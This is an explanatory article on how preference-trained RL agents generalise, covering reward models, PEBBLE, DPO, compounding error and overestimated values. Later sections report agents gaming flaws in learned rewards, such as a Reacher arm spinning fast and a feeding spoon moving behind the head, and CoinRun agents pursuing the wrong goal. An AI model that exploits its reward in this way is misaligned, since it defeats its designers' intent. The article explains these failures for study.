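# Generalisation of preference-trained agents to new tasks and states

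## How agents learn from preferences, and what counts as new to them

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent using comparisons of its behaviour. A teacher, either a person or a program, judges which of two short pieces of behaviour is better, and an algorithm trains the agent to behave more like the preferred pieces. The approach suits tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a score. Many of the agents are simulated or real robots. Generalisation is how well an agent performs in situations that were not in its training data, for example when a robot that practised with sixteen objects has to pick up a new one.

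A robot arm that has to put a carrot on a plate illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the carrot and the plate. An *action* is a command to the arm, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a recorded sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the one second in which the gripper closes on the carrot. A *reward* is a number attached to each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the function that computes the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

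Good reward functions are hard to write. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (*PEBBLE*, 2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the reward that came with a standard benchmark, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 comparisons from a person instead, it learned to walk on both legs.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this kind of training up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip, which gave one preference label per pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to score every step in a way that accounted for these choices, and the policy then trained on the scores. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks.

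The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the rewards sum to 5 over a segment in which the arm lifts the carrot, and to 3 over a segment in which the gripper only brushes it. The formula gives 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1), or about 0.88. Sums of 105 and 103 would give the same result, because only the difference between the sums matters.

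Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the labelled pairs:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. In the carrot case, the loss is 0.13 if the teacher chose the lift and 2.13 if the teacher chose the brush. A confident wrong prediction therefore gives a much larger loss than a confident right one, and training moves the two sums towards the teacher's order.

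Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference if the segments are equally long. Over H steps both sums grow by Hc, and the common factor e^(Hc) cancels from the fraction. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" for this reason and rescaled them to an average of zero. The factors don't cancel when the segments differ in length. If the sum of 5 came from ten steps and the sum of 3 from twelve, adding 1 per step would bring both sums to 15 and the prediction to 0.5.

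Adding a constant to the reward can also change what the policy learns when episodes can end early, because a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. Christiano's group removed early endings from its tasks for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, which the agent was supposed to learn from the comparisons.

### The PEBBLE loop

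Christiano's group used training algorithms that learn only from fresh experience and so need a lot of data. PEBBLE, which later methods often build on, keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly.

1. *Exploration.* Before the teacher answers anything, the policy trains for 10,000 steps on a reward for variety. The quantity to increase is state entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's visits spread over the possible states. Since the exact value is intractable, PEBBLE rewards each state s by log‖s − s<sup>k</sup>‖, where s<sup>k</sup> is its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. A state far from everything visited so far earns a lot. The carrot robot would sweep its arm across the table and sometimes knock the carrot, instead of twitching near its starting pose, and the teacher would have something worth comparing.
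2. *Queries.* The algorithm picks pairs of segments and asks the teacher for labels. By default it picks pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to even.
3. *Reward fitting.* Three reward networks train on all the labels collected so far, using the loss above.
4. *Relabelling.* The rewards stored in the buffer came from an older reward model, so PEBBLE recomputes every one of them with the new model.
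5. *Soft actor-critic updates.* A network called the critic estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after action a in state s. Its training shrinks the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′), where r is the relabelled reward, γ the discount on later rewards and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state. The policy, or actor, trains to minimise α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a). This favours actions with a high Q while the α term keeps some randomness in the choice.

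The policy meanwhile gathers new experience, and steps 2 to 5 repeat. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as soft actor-critic with the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method with a newer algorithm performed worse than that same algorithm with the true reward. When Lee and colleagues added PEBBLE's components one at a time for a four-legged walker, relabelling greatly improved performance on the task the agent was practising, and exploration improved it further.

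### Learning without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, trains language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where a person preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> to answer y<sub>l</sub>. It starts from a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, normally the model before preference training. If a policy π is the best possible one for some reward, given a penalty of strength β for straying from the reference, then that reward must equal β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Inside the Bradley-Terry formula the extra term cancels, as the added constant did above. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

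$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Minimising the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

For a robot, the answers become trajectories and the prompt becomes the starting state with its instruction. The extra term cancels cleanly only if both trajectories begin in the same state. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* that contrasting trajectories from one initial state are hard to obtain in robotics. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, collects no new experience, and produces no separate reward network that could later be used to train a different robot.

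### Scripted teachers and the usual benchmarks

Comparing several methods over ten runs each would take many human judgements, so most experiments use a scripted teacher, a program that prefers segment A to segment B exactly when the benchmark's true rewards sum to more over A. The agent never receives the true reward, but the experimenters can use it afterwards to score the agent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added flawed versions of this teacher: one flips a tenth of its labels, another gives more weight to the end of a segment, and others answer partly at random, declare ties or skip pairs in which neither segment is any good. Scripted teachers are not an exact substitute for people, since *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some methods do better with a scripted teacher than with people on easy tasks.

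The most widely used simulated tasks come from two collections, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. The Control Suite provides locomotion tasks, such as making a cheetah-like body run or a four-legged one walk, and the usual measure is total true reward. Meta-World provides 50 manipulation tasks, all for the Sawyer robot arm, such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole, and the measure is the share of attempts that succeed.

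Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed *Meta-World*, a collection of tasks, for algorithms that learn "entirely new, held-out tasks" faster. Two of its standard divisions, described in *Meta-World+* (2025), provide 10 or 45 training tasks and test on 5 others. Preference research has often used Meta-World differently. The PEBBLE experiments used six of its tasks and the B-Pref experiments two, and both scored each agent on the same task it had trained on. Using Meta-World therefore does not guarantee that a study tests agents on anything new. Even the held-out tasks all share the same arm and set of actions, as *METTA* (2026) notes in a study that still relies on them, so they do not test whether an agent can generalise to a different arm or different actions.

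### Four kinds of novelty

"New" can mean several things for the carrot robot, and they make different demands.

| What is new | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen states of a known task | The carrot lies at the edge of the table, or slips from the gripper halfway | Where the robot finds itself |
| Unseen objects or scenes | A courgette replaces the carrot; the table has a different surface | What the camera shows, and often how to grip |
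| An unseen task | The carrot must go into the sink | What counts as success, and so the reward |
| An unseen body or physics | The arm has a different gripper; the carrot is heavier or more slippery | What each action does, and sometimes which actions exist |

The rows correspond roughly to the parts of a formal framework in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In this framework, a "context" determines the starting states, the observations, the reward and the effects of actions, and it stays fixed during an episode. The framework holds the set of actions constant, so a robot body with different controls falls partly outside it.

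*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) divides changes more finely, into 22 kinds, sorted by whether they affect the image, the instruction or the movements that the task requires. A new table surface affects only the image. A heavier carrot that looks the same affects only the movements. Replacing the carrot with a courgette affects all three, since it looks different, has a different name and needs a different grip. A poor result on "unseen objects" can therefore have several causes, so a test that varies one thing at a time is more informative.

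The kind of novelty also determines which learned parts of a preference-trained agent remain useful. When the carrot lies in an unusual place, the old comparisons still describe the right goal, but the policy may act badly and the reward model may misjudge states that no segment contained. A reward model that is perfectly accurate about plates rewards the wrong outcome when the carrot has to go into the sink.

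### Measuring transfer

Transfer, in what follows, means performance on a task, scene, body or set of states that the experimenters deliberately held out of training. A common summary of it is the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{new} - \text{familiar}}{\text{familiar}}$$

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. One version learned by reinforcement learning on a task reward and the other by imitating demonstrations, both without preference labels. In simulation, the reinforcement-learning version put familiar objects on a plate in 93.8% of attempts and unseen objects in 71.4%, a relative drop of 24%. The imitation version fell from 78.1% to 45.3%, a relative drop of 42%. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement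 Learning* (2026) repeated the reinforcement-learning runs and came close to the original results.

The drop can mislead if it is reported without the success rates. On unseen tables the reinforcement-learning version fell by 10% and the imitation version by 8%, but the reinforcement-learning version still succeeded more often, at 84.4% against 71.9%. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to show no gap on a closely related measure, the plain difference between training and test scores. They recommend using such figures to supplement the test score.

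Preference research more often reports a learning curve, which plots the score on the training task against the amount of experience or the number of labels. A curve that rises sooner shows that the agent needed less experience (sample efficiency) or fewer labels (feedback efficiency) to learn that task. It cannot show transfer, because nothing in the test was held out. Kirk's group observes that when the training and test environments are identical, the gap between training and test performance is zero by definition, whether the agent has learned a flexible skill or memorised one routine. Random starting positions weaken this objection slightly, but if they come from the same range as in training, they still test the agent inside its training distribution.

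Claims about efficiency and generalisation are easily confused. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Diffusion Models*, write that generated experience enables "better generalization", but their headline results concern efficiency: higher scores than PEBBLE on most of the tasks tested and similar scores with half the labels. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), on training VLAs by reinforcement learning, reports the two separately. In a familiar scene, its method reached 90% success in 80 training steps, while the standard algorithm needed about 240. Average success under unseen textures, lighting, target poses and clutter, which could not have been inferred from the training speed, rose from 77.9% to 87.0%.

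Efficiency can improve while transfer gets worse. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that, in a simulated running task, a longer training budget raised the original agent's score but lowered the scores of new agents trained from scratch on the reward function learned during the original agent's training.

The term "zero-shot" also varies in meaning. Kirk's survey uses it to mean no further training in the test environments and no data from them. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a method that needs no human labels for a new task, although the policy still trains on that task at length. The method transfers knowledge of what people prefer, but the robot learns the movements afresh.

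## Why a policy fails in states it has not visited

A robot trained on a perfectly accurate reward can still fail when it meets something new, because the reward shapes the policy only in states that training reaches. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation of demonstrations, without preference labels, but it is also relevant to preference-trained agents. PEBBLE, for instance, trains soft actor-critic on the learned reward just as it would on the true one, so the agent has the usual weaknesses of soft actor-critic in addition to any errors in the reward model.

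### States without data

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the states in the data. Two networks that choose identical actions in all of those states have the same training loss, even if they act differently elsewhere. For example, if the data contains no carrots at the edge of the table, one network might reach for a carrot there while the other drives the gripper into the wood. What a network does in states outside the data depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the course of its training. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, note that no method can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new states without wider data coverage or some assumption about structure.

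A policy can fail in a state that differs only slightly from those it has visited. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks around a grid and earns a reward for each line segment covered for the first time. Touching an enemy ends the episode. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. When the experimenters filled in a single segment before the start, one trained agent's reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been, although the board was slightly closer to completion.

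Witty's group tested agents in two kinds of states. Off-policy states can occur in the game, but not when the agent follows its own policy. The group obtained them from human players, from other trained agents, and by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules, but no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them. To create these, the group moved the player's starting position, removed or shifted enemies, added a segment, or filled in up to four segments. The agents did worst with filled segments and random starting positions, where they mostly stood still and the episode often ended before they had covered one segment.

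Agents trained directly on these two variants earned 77% and 90% of what the original agent earned in the normal game, so the variants were not simply harder games. The result for removed enemies is less clear, because even an agent trained on that variant earned only 14%.

Amidar always starts in the same way and contains no randomness, so an agent can do well by memorising a route. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh ran a comparable test on simulated robots in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robot bodies and four training methods. They kept the best 100 of each agent's 200 trajectories and drew five states from each trajectory. Another agent, a "stranger", then took over from those states, and failed if the robot fell and the simulator stopped the run. The original agent almost always continued from the same states without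 falling, so they were recoverable.

The table shows average failure rates when both agents were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm that learns from experience collected by the current policy.

| Simulated robot | Soft actor-critic, own states | Soft actor-critic, stranger's states | PPO, own states | PPO, stranger's states |
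|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The rates varied a lot between pairs of agents, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for soft actor-critic on the humanoid, but the overall pattern is clear. Each humanoid agent ran in its own fixed posture, and an agent that took over from another had to correct the other's posture before it could run. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents, the states of different agents hardly overlapped. The four-legged ant rarely falls in any posture, which probably explains why unfamiliar states harmed it so little.

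Changing only the starting states in training removed much of the problem. When soft actor-critic agents began most of their training episodes in states from eight other agents, the humanoid's failure rate dropped from 38.0% to 11.4%. Using states from just one other agent raised the rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's trajectories. Another version needed no other agents. It restarted each agent from points in its own earlier trajectories and lowered the rate to 5.8%, with no loss in the ordinary test. The reward and the robot stayed the same, so most of these failures seem to have happened because training covered too few states.

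### Compounding error

Outside an experiment, an agent often reaches unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. For example, a robot's gripper might close half a centimetre too far to the left and nudge the carrot it is reaching for. If no training trajectory contains a carrot in that position, the next action is less reliable than the last and may push the carrot further away.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that imitates an expert. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the learner's policy and π* the expert's, then

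$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error of 0.001 and 50 steps, the extra cost can reach 50² × 0.001 = 2.5. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05.

The two figures differ by a factor of 50 because a mistake can affect every later step. An average error of 0.001 over 50 steps allows for a 5% chance of a mistake on the first step and none later. If that mistake puts the learner in a state from which it never recovers, it incurs the full loss on all 50 steps, for an expected total of 2.5 (5% of 50). If mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, the same reasoning gives about 1.3. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

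*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) showed that the extra cost is at most uTε if an expert who takes over after one wrong action can recover with no more than u added to the cost. In the example, this gives 0.15 for u = 3. However, ε must now be the error in the states that the learner visits. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, has the expert give the right action for every state the learner reached, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

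PEBBLE does something similar without an expert, since its policy keeps gathering experience and the teacher compares segments of that experience. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has no such correction. Ross and Bagnell's bound concerns imitation and does not strictly apply to DPO, but a DPO policy can drift away from its data in the same way.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses later theory in which the penalty for long tasks can vanish when the learner minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language models train this way. The result requires the learner's action probabilities to be close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, which is a strict measure. That is feasible when actions come from a limited list, such as words or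 chess moves. But if the expert moves the gripper exactly 2 cm and the learner moves it 2.001 cm, the Hellinger distance counts the two actions as completely different.

For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that error can grow much faster than the square of the horizon. This holds even when the expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and the system is exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a small push dies away quickly. There are tasks of this kind where any learner with a policy as simple as the expert's makes larger errors during execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times larger after 50 steps.

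The proof uses two slightly different systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow.

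In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation drifted increasingly off course. Random actions and no action produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise step by step, did better than ordinary imitation. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, without checking the state in between, helped further. The theorem describes a worst case and does not predict that every robot arm will behave like this, but it suggests why these two techniques help in robotics even when there is only one way to do the task. The group also proved that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data is spread widely enough over the states and the expert's actions keep the system stable.

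### Overestimated values

Reinforcement learning has a problem that imitation does not, because the policy follows the critic's estimates of future reward. Suppose that in some state the data contains none of three possible actions, that each is really worth 5, and that the critic estimates them at 4, 5 and 7. The policy favours the third action because its estimate is highest. The critic then uses the 7 to compute the value of the preceding state, so the excess of 2 is passed back to earlier states, reduced only by the discount γ. The estimate of 4 has less effect because the policy avoids that action. Random errors in both directions therefore lead to values that are too high.

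An agent that can still act will eventually try the third action, receive 5 and correct the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains only on stored trajectories, so it cannot correct its estimates this way. Park and colleagues describe the overestimation that can result as potentially catastrophic, and most offline algorithms include some defence against it. One defence is to lower the estimates for actions outside the data, and another is to compute values only from actions in the data.

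Witty and colleagues checked whether the Amidar agents, which had trained by playing the game, overestimated the values of states. In the normal game, the agents' errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agents always overestimated, and they earned the least reward where they overestimated most. This evidence is less direct than it seems, because the researchers compared each estimate with the reward the agent went on to earn. If the agent stood still, an estimate that would have been right for a competent player counted as too high.

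The critic did better in the relay experiment, where its estimates gave some warning of failure. When soft actor-critic agents took over a humanoid from other soft actor-critic agents, their average Q was 103 in the states from which they then fell and 305 in those from which they kept running, compared with 590 in their own states. The method that restarted agents from their own past trajectories used this by choosing restart points with a low Q. The two findings are compatible, because an estimate can drop in an unfamiliar state and still be too high.

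To test whether the critic is what mainly holds offline agents back, Park and colleagues compared two ways of deriving a policy from the same critic's value estimates. One imitates the actions in the data, giving more weight to those of high value. The other adjusts the policy's actions directly towards higher estimated value while keeping them close to the data. The second did as well as the first or better in 15 of 16 settings, so a large part of the shortfall came from how the policy used the critic.

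They then measured the policy's error, meaning how far its actions were from a near-optimal expert's, in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the policy visited when it ran. On six simulated tasks, including mazes and manipulation with a robot hand, they let offline-trained agents keep learning from fresh experience. In many of the tasks, performance improved while the error on the first two sets stayed flat. Only the error in the policy's own states fell, and it was also the best predictor of performance.

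Overestimation is not harmless on this evidence, since the algorithm in that test already had a defence against it. With the defence in place, the main weakness was the policy's behaviour in new states. A further experiment points the same way. At test time, the group shifted each action a little in the direction in which the frozen critic's estimate rose:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

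Here β sets the size of the shift. The shift improved performance on many tasks, which would be surprising if the critic had been useless in those states. Wider coverage also helped. As the experimenters added more noise to the expert that collected the data, it chose worse actions but reached more states, and agents trained on the data generally improved.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The agents described so far mostly became clumsy or passive in new states, but an agent can also stay skilful and do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters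 moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward was correct, but "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour in every training level. Comparisons of clips from those levels would not have distinguished the two goals either. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

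The success rate alone can make the failure hard to see, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent ran past coins that it could have collected.

Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem in this game. Langosco's group found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was originally in the upper right corner during training, and agents kept heading for that corner until the cheese could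 appear in quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose an agent is meant to reach the cheese, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Real training stops short of the optimum, and if a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable, training can end with this agent.

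Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible policy's return in a level and the agent's. The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so training concentrates on the levels that expose the mistake. They proved that, in the idealised case, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling of levels, though they sometimes failed. The method needs a reward that is reliable in the unusual levels that expose mistakes, and a reward learned from comparisons may not be.

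*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined which goals agents pick up, using 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and the others learned a second target afterwards. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, but the agents' choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

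Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and agents continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second. The order of training could change the final preferences considerably. In a similar test, Langosco's group had found that colour mattered more than shape. Their agents, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A rule such as "networks prefer shape" may therefore not hold in a different set-up.

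### Uncertainty about the environment

An agent may also fail because training teaches it to act as if it were certain. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

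The map shows where the otters are, so in principle the robot observes everything it needs. But because its training was limited, several ways of reading maps fit the zoos it has seen, and it cannot tell which is right. Ghosh et al. call this implicit partial observability. Formally, the agent faces a partially observed decision problem in which one of the environments that fit the training data is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent has to act without being told which.

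A guessing game demonstrates the effect. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A DQN learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. This worked perfectly on the training pictures, but when the agent misjudged a new picture, it repeated the wrong answer over and over.

Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess, and the game ends after a correct guess or 50 wrong ones. An agent that always says "shirt" loses 50 points a fifth of the time, or 10 on average. An agent that says "shirt" first and then "coat" loses 0.2 on average. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, saying "shirt" two-thirds of the time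 and "coat" one-third, and it loses 0.8 on average. All three do equally well on the training pictures, where the answer is certain. A robot makes the first agent's mistake when it closes its gripper on empty air beside a carrot, opens it and closes it again in the same place.

Making the policy random only partly solves the problem. Soft actor-critic rewards randomness through its α term, but it does not adjust that reward to how much uncertainty the training data leaves. Ghosh and colleagues proved that policies with this kind of general-purpose randomness can perform arbitrarily badly in new environments. A good maze-solver would act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random only where it was unsure.

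The LEEP algorithm trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy, which gives substantial probability to any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. LEEP's developers tested it on four games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. They trained on 200 levels and tested on new levels from the same generator. LEEP clearly beat PPO on three games and equalled it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Distral, a method for learning several tasks together, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve performance on new ones as LEEP did.

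## Why a reward learned from comparisons misleads outside its data

In CoinRun and other cases of goal misgeneralisation, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A preference-trained agent has a further problem, because its reward is a network's estimate from a limited set of comparisons. The basic method trains the policy to maximise this estimate without keeping it within the range of behaviour that the teacher compared. Outside that range, the scores depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, and training moves the policy towards states where they are too high.

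Suppose the state is a single number x and the true reward is −|x|, so the best state is 0. Every segment the teacher saw has x below 0, where −|x| and x are equal. A reward model that has learned the reward x therefore predicts each label exactly as well as the true reward does, and would do the same on new comparisons from that range. At x = 1, however, the true reward is −1 and the learned reward is +1. A policy trained on the learned reward moves right, passes 0 and keeps going. By x = 10, it receives a learned reward of +10 per step, while the true reward is −10.

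Even a million more comparisons with x below 0 would not help correct the wrong reward, but a single comparison between x = −0.5 and x = 1 would, because the teacher would probably choose x = −0.5 and the wrong reward predicts that it would choose x = 1.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set as the rewards that fit the feedback equally well, and proposes choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward in that set. If the set contains only the two rewards above, the worst-case reward is x to the left of 0 and −x to the right, so the cautious choice is 0, which is correct. A neural network can represent far more than two candidates, and finding the worst of them is much harder.

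### A good estimate can still lead to a bad choice

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a reward estimate can converge while the policy based on it stays bad. In their simplest setting, the agent takes one action and the task ends. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights θ*, and the learner estimates the weights from n comparisons by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

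$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant. The matrix Σ weights each direction of error by how much the compared actions differed in that direction, so an error that the comparisons hardly probed counts for little. The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. Yet there are problems of this kind in which the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

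For example, suppose A is the best of three actions, with a true reward 1 higher than B's, and the data contains 999 comparisons of A with C but only one of A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher chooses B in that one comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. When that happens, the fitted reward ranks B above A and the policy picks B, so the expected loss is at least 0.27. More comparisons of A with C don't reduce this loss, although they make the mistake about B a smaller part of the average error.

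Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data. If the data meets a coverage condition, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example, B would need more than one lucky comparison to overtake A. The proof assumes that the features are known and the reward is linear in them, so it does not cover a neural network that learns its own features.

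### Accurate reward models, failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this failure in simulated robots. In what they call reward misidentification, the learned reward has a low error on held-out comparisons, but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. Their three main tasks were reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon (Feeding) and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

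The researchers started with a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced trajectories ranging from excellent to useless. A scripted teacher compared every pair among 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories. The reward model's input included all the information needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps and averaged the results over three runs.

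| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning probably does not explain these results, because the algorithm found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward got a return of 45.0 under that reward, while the successful policy got only 3.4. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher by this measure in the other two tasks.

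That behaviour differed between tasks. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But good trajectories in the data had slightly more angular velocity than bad ones, and the model had learned a small bonus for speed. The policy spun the arm far faster than any in the data, which turned the small bonus into a large score.

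Feeding closely resembles the toy example with x. The true reward penalises the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position. It therefore gave a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head than for feeding the person. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

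More comparisons of the same kind had mixed effects. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but the rate in Itch Scratching stayed close to zero. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

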